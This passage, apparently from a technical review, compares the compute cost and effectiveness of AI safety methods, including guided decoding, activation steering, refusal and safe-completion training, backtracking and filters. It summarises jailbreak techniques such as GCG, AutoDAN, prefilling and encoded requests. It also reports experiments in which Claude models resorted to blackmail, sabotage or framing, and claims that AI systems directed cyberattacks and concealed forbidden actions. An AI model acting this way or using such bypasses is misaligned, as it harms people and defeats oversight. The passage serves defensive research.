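These slowdowns reflect the test software more than guidance in general. The Llama Guard test generated three answers per prompt, so its slowdown doesn't measure that of an ordinary filter. Inserting a fixed opening takes almost no computing, so most of its slowdown probably comes from the surrounding software. AlignBeam raised the time per prompt on Llama-3.1-8B from 3.3 to 16.9 seconds. It spent about 30% of the 16.9 seconds extending three answers by five mixed tokens each, or roughly a third of a second per token. Ordinary generation took about 22 milliseconds per token if answers reached the 150-token limit. The anchor adds only about 38% to the arithmetic of a step, so better software should be much faster.

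Another large part of the compute goes to writing three complete answers, which may be unnecessary. Skipping the harm rating and returning the answer that the mixed probabilities ranked first raised refusals on AdvBench from 94.4% to 97.9%. The rating mainly reduced refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless and harmful prompts that look alike, from 46.4% to 40.0%.

### Looking up dangerous phrases

A much lower overhead comes from Das, Jain and Chadha (2025), in *TRACE*, who present a framework called TraceAlign. Its decoding method, Prov-Decode, builds on beam search. Before extending a partial answer, it checks whether the new token would complete a phrase from an index of unsafe training documents. It then scores the matching phrase by rarity:

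score = −(sum of log(token's frequency in the training data)).

A token that appears once per 100,000 tokens of training data adds 11.5 to the score. If the total exceeds 20, the method blocks the token. In the guidance rule, this blocking amounts to a safety estimate that can only be zero or one.

On LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, with a batch of eight prompts on one Nvidia A100, Prov-Decode took 17.8% longer than beam search without the check. Beam search already kept five partial answers per prompt, so the overhead relative to ordinary sampling would be higher. The same comparison reported overheads of 110% to 140% for GeDi and 90% to 120% for PALMS. PALMS is a fine-tuning method and shouldn't slow the model at all, so the figures for rival methods may be unreliable.

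In tests on another model, OLMo-2, Prov-Decode lowered the share of unsafe answers from 41.8% to 12.4% on the team's own benchmark and refused 1.9% of safe prompts. But it works by matching text, so a paraphrase can get past it. The score measures rarity rather than harm. Five tokens that each make up 1% of the training data already score 23, so even a fairly ordinary phrase can trigger a veto if it appears in the index. The method also requires access to the training data, which few companies publish.

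### Adding a vector to the activations

Activation steering changes the values inside the network, and it comes closest to the advocates' ideal of guidance without extra computing. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, studied a standard method, contrastive activation addition. To find a vector for refusal, a researcher collects questions that each have two possible answers, one that refuses and one that complies. The researcher runs both through the model and records the activations at one layer. The vector is the average difference:

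*v* = average of (activations with refusal − activations with compliance).

Because both answers in a pair follow the same question, subtracting them removes most of what the question itself contributes. While the model writes, software adds the vector to that layer's activations at every token:

new activations = old activations + α × *v*.

A positive α pushes the model towards refusal and a negative one pushes it away. A probe uses a similar set of numbers to read activations instead of changing them.

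For Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 activations at the chosen layer, steering takes about 8,000 operations per token. The model itself needs about 16 billion, so steering adds roughly 0.00005%. Steering also needs no second model or extra cache.

Raj tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours, including refusal, flattery and made-up facts. On multiple-choice questions, steering raised the average probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points, while random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. The best layer to steer was usually near the middle of the network, though it varied by model.

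Free-form answers were harder to control than multiple-choice ones. A language model rated the strength of refusal in each answer from 0 to 4. Steering away from refusal lowered the average from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering towards refusal also lowered it slightly, to 2.51. A vector that works on multiple-choice tests may therefore fail to make a chatbot refuse more.

### Losses on harmless tasks, and steering only when needed

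Adding the same vector at every token also affects answers that need no correction. Raj set the strength of each vector with the aim of lowering accuracy on three standard tests by no more than 3 percentage points. Only 40 of the 55 resulting settings both remained effective and stayed within that limit on new questions.

Losses were larger on tests that weren't used to choose the steering strength. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell by an average of 10.24 percentage points. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by an average of 6.63%. These averages cover all seven behaviours and both directions of steering, so they don't show the effect of a refusal vector alone. The math test had only 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases.

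*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found smaller losses. Accuracy on two knowledge tests typically changed by less than 5 points, though one change reached 12.3 points. However, steering raised the success rate of jailbreaks, so a vector meant to change one behaviour can also weaken a safeguard.

*PatchBench* (2026) used an always-on refusal vector as a baseline. The vector produced many refusals on harmful prompts but noticeably worsened the answers to harmless ones. Conditional steering is meant to avoid this by adding the vector only when a trigger, such as a probe, fires.

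*GAPS* (2026) decides separately for each activation whether to steer. It models the activation's usual values under the desired and undesired behaviour as two bell curves, and steers only if the current value fits the undesired curve better. For example, if the curves are equally wide, with the desired one centred on 0 and the undesired one on 2, it steers when the value is above 1. These checks take about as much compute as adding the vector, so the total remains tiny.

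A condition for steering helps only if it leaves harmless text alone. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method meant to make Llama-3.3-70B more honest also classed neutral tokens as "dishonest", so it steered harmless answers too strongly. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 16. The same method largely preserved the model's abilities when it steered towards compassion.

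### Combining steering with speculative decoding

Steering also has to work with speculative decoding, the speed-up in which a small draft model proposes tokens for the main model to check in one pass. In the exact version, the server accepts a proposed token with probability

min(1, main model's probability ÷ draft model's probability).

When speculative decoding first rejects a proposed token, it draws a replacement from a corrected distribution and discards the remaining proposals. The output follows the main model's probabilities exactly.

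To preserve steering, the server has to use the steered probabilities in this check. With activation steering, it adds the vector at every position during the main model's pass, which takes almost no extra compute. With guided generation, the scorer has to rate every proposed position, including those the server then discards. AlignBeam would be easier to combine with speculative decoding, because it changes only the first few tokens and the rest of the answer could be decoded normally with that method.

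Steering can also make the draft model's proposals less accurate. If the server accepts each proposal with probability *a* and the draft model proposes *n* tokens at a time, the average number of tokens gained per pass is

(1 − *a*^(*n*+1)) ÷ (1 − *a*).

With four proposals and an acceptance rate of 80%, each pass produces 3.4 tokens. If steering lowered the rate to 60%, each pass would produce 2.3, about 31% fewer. Measuring overhead without speculative decoding can therefore understate the slowdown on a production server. Steering the draft model the same way might recover some lost speed.

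Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested whether an unsafe draft model can make the main model's answers less safe when the main model always picks its most probable token. Kadadekar trained one draft model to prefer harmful answers, and all 4,006 outputs were identical to those with an ordinary draft model. In a separate comparison with the main model running alone, about 9% of 2,859 outputs differed because of rounding, but only 10 changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse. The draft model affected speed but had almost no effect on safety. A steered main model should have the same control over its output, but Kadadekar tested only unsteered models and so did not measure how much steering slows generation.

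## The case for training the model to avoid harm itself

Safety training changes the model's weights before it is used, while filters and guided generation leave the weights alone and add computation each time the model runs. Advocates point out that a developer does this training once, however many answers the model later writes. They also argue that a trained model can give a partial answer where a filter can only block. For example, when asked about lock-picking, the model can explain why cheap locks fail and leave out the instructions.

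How much compute safety training saves depends on the filter it replaces. Suppose training takes 10,000 GPU-hours and the service then uses a million GPU-hours a year to write answers (both numbers are invented). A filter that adds 23.7% to the compute for answers, like Anthropic's in 2025, would use 10,000 GPU-hours in about 15 days, while one that adds 1%, like its successor, would take a year. By then the company may have replaced the model. When the filter adds so little compute, the main reason to choose training is therefore the quality of the answers.

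### Refusal training

The traditional method has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs harmful prompts with refusals and trains the model to imitate the refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. At run time, a refusal takes less compute than a full answer because the model writes perhaps 20 tokens instead of 500.

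Refusal training treats each prompt as either safe or unsafe, which makes the model's response sensitive to wording. For example, in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's reasoning model o3 twice for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it was worded more bluntly.

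The all-or-nothing choice also causes over-refusal. Many questions in biology and computer security are "dual-use", meaning both researchers and attackers might ask them. A developer who can only train the model to comply or refuse has to either turn away many researchers or help some attackers.

### Reasoning about the rules before answering

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for o1 and o3, trains a model to work out which safety rules apply before it answers. Putting the rules in the prompt is the simplest way to get such reasoning, but Pathmanathan and Huang explain that a policy covering every kind of harm is long, which slows the service, and that the model may overlook the relevant passage. Even if the server keeps the policy's key-value cache, it has to read that cache at every decoding step, about 0.66 GB each time for a 5,000-token policy on Llama-3.1-8B.

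Deliberative alignment moves the policy into the weights:

1. The developer gives a reasoning model a prompt together with the policy for that type of request.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer.
3. A judge model discards examples with unsafe answers.
4. The developer deletes the policy from the prompt and trains the model on what remains: the prompt, the reasoning and the answer.
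5. Reinforcement learning refines the result.

The prompt is now short, but the model uses tokens to reason about the rules. In an illustrative case, it writes 100 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer. Decoding then takes 20% more compute, and at 20 milliseconds per token the user waits 2 seconds longer for the first visible word. If the model reasons for 100 tokens and then refuses in 20, it still writes far less than a full answer. The total extra compute therefore depends mostly on how often the model reasons about the rules on harmless requests, which make up nearly all traffic. A model that already reasons at length about every question may need few additional tokens for safety.

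### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

OpenAI's next method, safe completions, keeps this reasoning but changes the reward. During fine-tuning, the model learns to choose among three responses: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal that suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the answer's helpfulness from 0 to 1 and another scores its safety from 0 to 1. Then

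reward = helpfulness × safety.

With invented scores for a dual-use question, the rewards might be:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation, no operational detail | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Pandit and colleagues' best-of-N score subtracts a penalty for harm, so enough helpfulness can outweigh a small penalty. Multiplying by a safety score instead prevents this for the worst answers, since a safety score of zero makes the reward zero.

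Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. The controlled comparison was between two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in safety training. The other was between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained with safe completions but which differs from o3 in many other ways. The team drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, generated four answers to each, and had a reasoning model grade them.

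In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made the model safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on others, except for a small decline on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

In the controlled comparison, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, where a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with useful alternatives scores up to 3. The human evaluation is more informative, because three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy.

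| Comparison | Judged safe: refusal training | Judged safe: safe completions | Refusal-trained model more helpful | Safe-completion model more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. The controlled pair gives the best estimate of the training method's effect, which is a large gain in helpfulness and a small gain in safety.

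The unsafe answers also became less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers. Some of the prompts were harmless questions that sounded dangerous. In the controlled comparison on this set, helpfulness rose by about half a point with no loss of safety, which suggests fewer needless refusals, though the comparison didn't measure those separately.

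OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports more mixed results for gpt-5-main, the faster model that answers most ChatGPT questions. The model handled requests about illicit behaviour better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, but did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's reviewers rated the sexual exploitation failures as low in severity.

The same document suggests how much the reasoning tokens contribute. On jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking gave an unsafe answer 0.5% of the time, and gpt-5-main did so 6.6% of the time. Both models had safe-completion training, but they differ in other ways besides reasoning, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

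### Disrupting harmful text from inside

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, train the model's activations directly instead of its choice of answer. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and runs both versions on the same text. On harmful text, training penalizes the new model as long as its activations point in a similar direction to the original's. On harmless text, it penalizes any difference between the two models' activations. When the trained model starts to write something harmful, its activations no longer support a sensible continuation, and the text tends to become incoherent.

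The method resembles activation steering, but the change is built into the weights, so it adds no computation per token. It can also disrupt a harmful answer partway through, so it doesn't depend on detecting that the prompt is harmful. But the user may get garbled text instead of an explanation, which is worse than a safe completion.

### Moving the retry inside one answer

Ordinary safety training gives the model no way to take back what it has written. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models that can write a special reset token and then start a new answer. The service delivers only the text after the token. Unlike a rejection loop, backtracking needs no filter at run time, and it keeps the discarded draft in the model's context, where it can help the model write something safer.

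The training uses pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer to the same prompt. Meta's classifier Llama Guard 2 identifies an opening of the unsafe answer that is recognizably unsafe. Fine-tuning teaches the model to follow this opening with a reset and the safe answer. Preference training then compares complete outputs. It favours an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe answer over the full unsafe answer, and a safe answer given in full over a safe answer that the model abandons for an unsafe one.

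Llama-3-8B reset on only 0.2% of the harmful test prompts after fine-tuning alone, but on 49.9% after preference training. The table compares the final model with one trained on the same safety data but without a reset token.

| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary safety training | With backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, always choosing the most probable token | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| Unsafe answers, choosing tokens at random by probability | 14.4% | 2.8% |
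| At least one unsafe answer in ten attempts | 66% | 16% |
| Attack success: forcing a compliant opening | 85.0% | 2.6% |
| Attack success: GCG, which searches for a disruptive suffix | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| Attack success: AutoDAN, which rewrites known jailbreaks | 84.0% | 37.0% |
| Attack success: search designed to prevent resets | 73.0% | 21.0% |

The second row lets us compare backtracking with retrying. If the ordinary model had the same 14.4% chance of giving an unsafe answer to every prompt, two attempts would both be unsafe only 2.1% of the time. In practice, choosing the safer of two answers left more than 2.8% of results unsafe, which was the backtracking model's rate. The failures must therefore have clustered on hard prompts, as they can in any rejection loop.

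On these prompts, backtracking delayed the first useful token by about a second on an Nvidia H100 and cut the rate of useful tokens by about 12%. If discarded text accounts for the whole loss, the model threw away about 12 tokens for every 88 it delivered. Since it restarted half its answers, each restart discarded text about 27% as long as an average answer.

Many resets were unnecessary. In one example, the model had already refused to write a tutorial on fake news, then reset and refused again. Preference training discouraged switching from a safe answer to an unsafe one, but not between two safe answers. The operator can reduce such resets by lowering the reset token's score before the model chooses each token. A small reduction removed most of the slowdown while keeping safety similar, but the largest reduction tested doubled the share of unsafe answers. Backtracking therefore has an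 adjustable threshold, much like a filter. On ordinary conversations, the model rarely reset and throughput hardly changed.

Starting over is wasteful when only one sentence in a long answer is faulty. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) proposes BSAFE, which lets the model go back to any point and replace only the faulty part, but the model must first repeat that part to identify it. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) replaces this repetition with two special tokens, one for the type of violation and one for how far to go back. If a 2,000-token answer ends with a 40-token insult, a full reset discards all 2,000 tokens, while the newer method discards 40 and adds two. Both methods let the operator adjust how readily the model backtracks for each type of violation, without retraining.

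### The safety tax on reasoning

Safety training can make a model worse at other tasks. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines this "safety tax" as

safety tax = reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after,

whenever the result is positive. A model that is as good afterwards, or better, has paid no tax.

*Safety Tax* (2025) measured a large loss of reasoning ability from safety training. Training models to reason had made them less safe, and further training on safety data restored their safety. When that data consisted of direct refusals, reasoning accuracy fell by 15.16 points for a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters and by 14.64 points for LIMO, another model. SafeChain, a dataset distilled from a related DeepSeek model, seemed to reduce the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning accuracy less but also improved its safety less.

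A loss of this size affects every later answer, including the harmless ones, which undermines the claim that a developer pays for training only once. The loss is also larger than the average 10-point drop in school mathematics that Raj found for activation steering, though the tests were different.

The loss depends heavily on the training data. Pathmanathan and Huang trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on safety reasoning written by a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, and the Qwen model's scores on general tests fell by 48% to 57%. Scores fell less when larger models wrote the reasoning. The proportion of safety data also matters. Zhang and colleagues first tried equal parts safety and general data, which made the models much less helpful and hardly any safer. They then settled on about 10% safety data and 90% general data. With that mixture and backtracking, Llama-3-8B's score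 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, rose from 6.68 to 7.12 out of 10, while the smaller Gemma-2-2B's fell from 5.20 to 4.96.

Later methods are meant to limit the loss. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers have shortened the safety reasoning in the training data and frozen the weights that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* begins with examples of safety reasoning, then selects prompts of moderate difficulty for reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

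*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that such methods reduce the tax but leave a slight loss. It defines the tax as something safety training "inevitably" causes. Llama's MT-Bench result is a counterexample for conversation, but it is weak evidence about difficult reasoning. The safest conclusion is that a double-digit loss comes from a poor training recipe, and that developers have to measure the remaining loss after each training run.

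### Changing the rules after training

When a policy changes, the developer has to write new examples, retrain the model and any probe built for it, and test all the model's abilities again. Retraining a filter instead would leave the model unchanged.

OpenAI's move to safe completions required new fine-tuning data and a new reward as well as new policy text. The old policy on wrongdoing required the model to refuse requests for advice or instructions. The new one is based on whether the answer would make harmful action materially easier, so the model can give a broad overview of how car thieves operate.

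The training run itself can be short. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search the literature, propose training methods and test them. In each trial, the agents trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 GPU. They tackled ten problems, including deception and jailbreaks, and for each found a method that clearly reduced the problem and largely preserved general ability. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

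Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) gives the example of privacy violations, which the agents measured on three public benchmarks. This approach works for a policy change only if someone can first build a benchmark for the new rule. The half hour also covers only one trial on an experimental model. A company that changes its main product has to train a larger model and repeat its safety and capability tests before release.

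### How far the training carries over

A developer can't train a model on every situation, so how reliably it avoids harm depends on how well its training generalizes. Its abilities may generalize further than its safety. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier attacks that got past GPT-4's safety training with requests in Zulu or in base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits. GPT-4 could understand these requests but hadn't learned to refuse them. The backtracking model that Zhang and colleagues trained was weakest against the AutoDAN attack, which used long prompts unlike anything in the model's training data.

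Old behaviour can also survive the training. Pathmanathan and Huang found that the traces of the original model in unsafe answers remained after reinforcement learning. Their best-of-eight selection still lowered attackers' success rates by 22% to 48% when used after that training.

The clearest experiment on generalization concerns an AI agent's own misconduct. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They compared several kinds of training data:

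| Training data | Amount | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | none | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with the right action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning for the action | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as a test-like dataset 28 times its size, even though its examples only showed the model talking to users, never acting as an agent. The result depended on the quality of the reasoning in the examples. Claude wrote each answer and then revised it to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that revision, misconduct rose to 19%.

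The two kinds of training differed more in broader audits of misbehaviour. Test-like training did not reduce misbehaviour there, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Training on test-like data can therefore be harmful, because the test no longer detects a problem that remains elsewhere. Anthropic used such data for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

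Documents can teach principles too. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, which lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that such documents also affect what a model learns later. Two models given the same safety fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of the desired behaviour they had been trained on first.

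These results show that training can generalize well, but not that it usually does. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

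The two accounts are compatible. Both come from Anthropic and describe training that fixes little beyond the cases it covers. Kutasov and colleagues found a way to do better on a limited set of tests, mostly with small and mid-sized Claude models. They caution that Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the misconduct tests doesn't rule out harmful actions in situations the tests don't cover.

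## Which design uses less compute for each delivered answer

Filters, retries, steering and safety training all add compute to the same job, so we can measure them in one unit, the compute a model needs to read a prompt and write one answer without any of these protections. We then measure a design by the number of units it uses for each answer that reaches a user.

### The rejection rate at which steering becomes cheaper

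Suppose a filter adds a fraction *f* of a unit to every attempt and rejects a share *q* of the answers. A rejection loop needs 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) attempts on average, so

cost of the loop = (1 + *f*) ÷ (1 − *q*).

Steering adds a fraction *s*, but the model writes the answer only once:

cost of steering = 1 + *s*.

The two are equal when

*q* = (*s* − *f*) ÷ (1 + *s*).

The loop uses less compute than steering below this break-even rate and more above it. The table uses four published overheads. Anthropic's current filter adds about 1%, and its 2025 filters added about 24%. Prov-Decode, which looks up dangerous phrases, adds 17.8%, and AlignBeam's low-compute setting adds about 100%.

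| Filter adds | Steering adds | Break-even rejection rate | Loop's cost if 1% of answers fail | Steering's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | about 50% | 1.02 | 2.00 |
| 1% | 17.8% | about 14% | 1.02 | 1.18 |
| 24% | 17.8% | none, steering is always cheaper | 1.25 | 1.18 |

Real rejection rates are usually far below 14%. Anthropic's production system refuses 0.05% of queries. If it retried each of those, the loop would use 1.0105 units of compute, so steering would use less only if it added less than about 1%. Activation steering and the fastest grammar engines stay below that limit, but guided generation with a second model doesn't. With the filter that adds 24%, steering uses less compute even if the filter never rejects anything. The compute used by the filter therefore matters more than the compute used by retries.

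The same calculation applies to safety training. If a model writes 100 tokens of safety reasoning before every 500-token answer, each answer uses about 1.2 units of compute. If it does so for only one request in 20, the average is 1.01 units. Training also lowers the rejection rate of any filter behind the model. If the filter uses 1% as much compute as writing the answer, and rejections fall from 5% to 1%, the loop would use 1.02 units per delivered answer instead of 1.06.

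### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every prompt is equally likely to fail. In the earlier example, where 1% of prompts fail 90% of the time, the loop averages 1.09 attempts and uses 1.10 units of compute with a filter that adds 1% to each attempt. Steering that adds 5% would use less. A limit on attempts reduces total compute but leaves some requests unanswered. For any one prompt, the compute per delivered answer stays the same, because a limit of *R* attempts multiplies both the mean number of attempts and the share of requests answered by 1 − *q*^*R*.

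The formula also leaves out two ways the loop can use less compute. If the filter can stop a bad answer after a fifth of its length, the break-even rates in the first two rows rise from 50% to 83% and from 14% to 45%. The formula also assumes that every retry reads the prompt again. With a 5,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, reading the prompt accounts for about 91% of the arithmetic. A server that still has the prompt's key-value cache can skip that work, so a retry takes about 0.09 units, compared with a full unit if the server has discarded the cache.

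A second model also takes up memory. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) measured 18 to 22 GiB for reward models with 8 billion parameters. On an 80 GB GPU, Llama-3.1-8B leaves room for the caches of about 15 requests of 32,000 tokens each. Adding such a reward model would reduce that to about 10, and smaller batches use more GPU time per token. A large filter has this problem as much as a guidance model does, but a probe avoids it. The paper also found that scoring a pool of answers with an 8-billion-parameter reward model took as much compute as generating the pool. That would make *f* about 100%, although this was partly because the reward models ran on slower software.

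When hardware has spare capacity, a method can use more compute without taking noticeably longer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* timed Llama-3.3-70B on four Nvidia H100s with one request at a time. Time per token differed by at most 0.67 milliseconds, about 1%, across three steering methods and the unsteered model, and one steered version was faster than the unsteered model. This is consistent with the small amount of arithmetic that activation steering adds, but a method that adds much more could also show no slowdown with one request at a time.

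A slowdown is not a reliable measure of extra compute. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) compared guided methods on one Nvidia A100. GenARM and CAGE both needed three network passes per token, but GenARM took 22.3 seconds per prompt and CAGE took 67.0, because CAGE also solved a small optimization problem with 50 variables at every token. In *ALIGNBEAM*, Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that the slowdown hardly depended on how much the two models were mixed. It was 5.7 times when they were mixed only to choose the opening tokens, 4.8 times with three mixed steps and 5.8 times with twenty.

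A slowdown also depends on the baseline, and Prov-Decode's was measured against a beam search with five partial answers. If that search uses five times the compute of ordinary sampling, Prov-Decode uses about 5.9 units, and its break-even rate against a 1% filter rises from 14% to 83%.

Finally, the formula doesn't measure how safe the delivered answers are, and it makes bad filters look more efficient, because a filter that misses more harm rejects fewer answers. *SFCoT* (2026) tested defences for Qwen3-8B on what appear to be 195 jailbreak prompts. Attacks succeeded 59.0% of the time without protection, 45.1% with a filter on the final output, and 12.3% with checks on each step of the model's reasoning. Comparing the compute of these two defences would mean little, since the filter stopped only about a quarter of the attacks that succeeded without protection. Other filters do far better,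 so the result doesn't count against filtering in general.

### Why guided search lost to best-of-N

A fairer test gives each method the same compute and compares how safe the answers are. *SAFFRON-1*, by Qiu and colleagues, reports such a test, in which best-of-N did better than beam search and tree search. The attack supplied the first ten tokens of each answer, and Llama 3 8B wrote up to 32 more.

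Scoring took up so much of the searches' compute because they called the scoring model, Llama Guard 3 1B, so often. Best-of-N calls it once per finished answer, while beam search calls it at every step for each continuation it considers. The 1-billion-parameter scorer needs about an eighth as much arithmetic per token as the 8-billion-parameter model that writes the answer. Rating eight candidate tokens per step therefore takes about as much compute as writing, even when a cache saves the scorer from rereading the text.

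Having tree search look two steps ahead didn't solve the problem. Compute rose from 80.7 to 86.9 trillion operations, and attack success fell from 90.6% to 87.5%, a difference of one prompt if the test used 32.

Qiu and colleagues add that the same searches do well in mathematics partly because the problems have a fixed answer, so a system can take a majority vote across many attempts. Safe replies to a harmful request can take many forms, so a system can't choose among them this way. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of search methods, lists compute and the quality of the scoring model as the two main bottlenecks for reasoning too.

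### What the new reward model changes

Qiu and colleagues replaced the scorer with a "multifurcation reward model", which rates every possible next token in one call. Their search, also called Saffron-1, keeps *N* partial answers and repeats four steps:

1. For each partial answer, the main model calculates the probabilities of the next token. The search considers only the most probable tokens, which together cover about 80%.
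2. The reward model reads each partial answer once and rates all possible next tokens.
3. The search rules out any token that never appeared in the reward model's training data.
4. It keeps the *N* extended answers with the highest ratings.

Partial answers with the same beginning share their key-value cache, which saves further compute.

The team trained the new model on 4 million token-level scores that Llama Guard gave to partial answers from an existing collection of conversations. For each partial answer, training corrects the prediction only for the token that came next, because scoring the alternatives would have required a separate Llama Guard call for each. The model's ratings of tokens missing from the collection are therefore arbitrary, so step 3 excludes those tokens. They include some non-English tokens, so the released model may work poorly in other languages. It also works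 only with models that divide text into the same tokens.

Most of the new model's ratings were within one point of Llama Guard's on a scale from about −10 to +10. Since the new model imitates Llama Guard, its advantage must come from using less compute per call, not from rating harm more accurately.

The next table compares the methods with roughly the compute of best-of-32.

| Share of attacks that succeeded | Ai2 Refusals (200 prompts) | Harmful HEx-PHI |
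|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Saffron-1 needed about 60 trillion operations to bring attack success down to around 40%, while the best alternative needed about 190 trillion. Best-of-N still did worse than Saffron-1 when Qiu and colleagues gave it the same shared cache, so the cache alone doesn't explain the gain. Widening Saffron-1's search from 1 to 32 partial answers lowered attack success on HEx-PHI from 82.7% to 38.2%, but widening it to 64 lowered attack success only to 33.6%.

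These savings are relative to other methods that use a lot of compute. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 0.5 trillion operations to write 32 tokens, so 60 trillion is more than 100 times as much. No service would use that much compute on every request, but one might use it on the few requests that a low-compute filter flags as suspicious.

Best-of-N with 32 attempts failed on 58.2% of HEx-PHI prompts. If every prompt had the same 89.7% chance of a harmful answer, all 32 attempts would be harmful only 3% of the time. So for many prompts, either the model almost never wrote a safe continuation or Llama Guard failed to rank a safe one first.

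Both test sets contain only harmful prompts, and the answers were much shorter than those of a typical chat service. Qiu and colleagues counted operations, not GPU time, so the threefold saving may be smaller or larger on a real server.

### Later tests of step-by-step guidance

The closest thing to a replication is Lin and Zhang's *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026). They used the same kind of attack on HEx-PHI prompts, but with newer Llama models and different reward models. They also tested methods that score a segment of text at a time instead of every token.

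| Method | What it scores | Attack success, 8B model | Attack success, 3B model | Minutes per 100 chat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | nothing | 54.0% | 67.8% | not reported |
| ARGS | candidate tokens | 43.1% | 64.8% | 212 |
| Best-of-64 | whole answers | 34.3% | 65.9% | 201 |
| CBS | segments | 34.9% | 63.5% | 327 |
| CARDS | segments | 35.6% | 60.5% | 92 |
| GGRO (Lin and Zhang's method) | segments | 26.2% | 59.4% | 252 |

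The times are for the 8-billion-parameter model on ordinary chat prompts, with answers of up to 150 tokens, so they give only a rough idea of the compute used in the attack test. ARGS took about as long as best-of-64 and stopped fewer attacks on the larger model, which agrees with Qiu and colleagues. But CARDS was within about a percentage point of best-of-64 on safety and took less than half the time. ARGS's weakness therefore seems to come from scoring every token separately, not from guidance in general.

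GGRO intervenes only where the model is uncertain, meaning that the next-token probabilities are spread widely enough. At each such point, it inserts a token chosen using the reward model's gradient, which shows how small changes to the text would affect the score. The model then continues to the next uncertain point. GGRO tries several versions of the segment and keeps the one with the highest score. At the setting Lin and Zhang recommend, inserted tokens make up about 10% of the answer. When the gradient was removed, which turned the method into best-of-N on segments, attack success rose from 26% to 38%.

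With the smaller model and a weaker reward model, no method lowered attack success by as much as 9 percentage points, and best-of-64 lowered it by only 2. Extra compute helps little when the scores don't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

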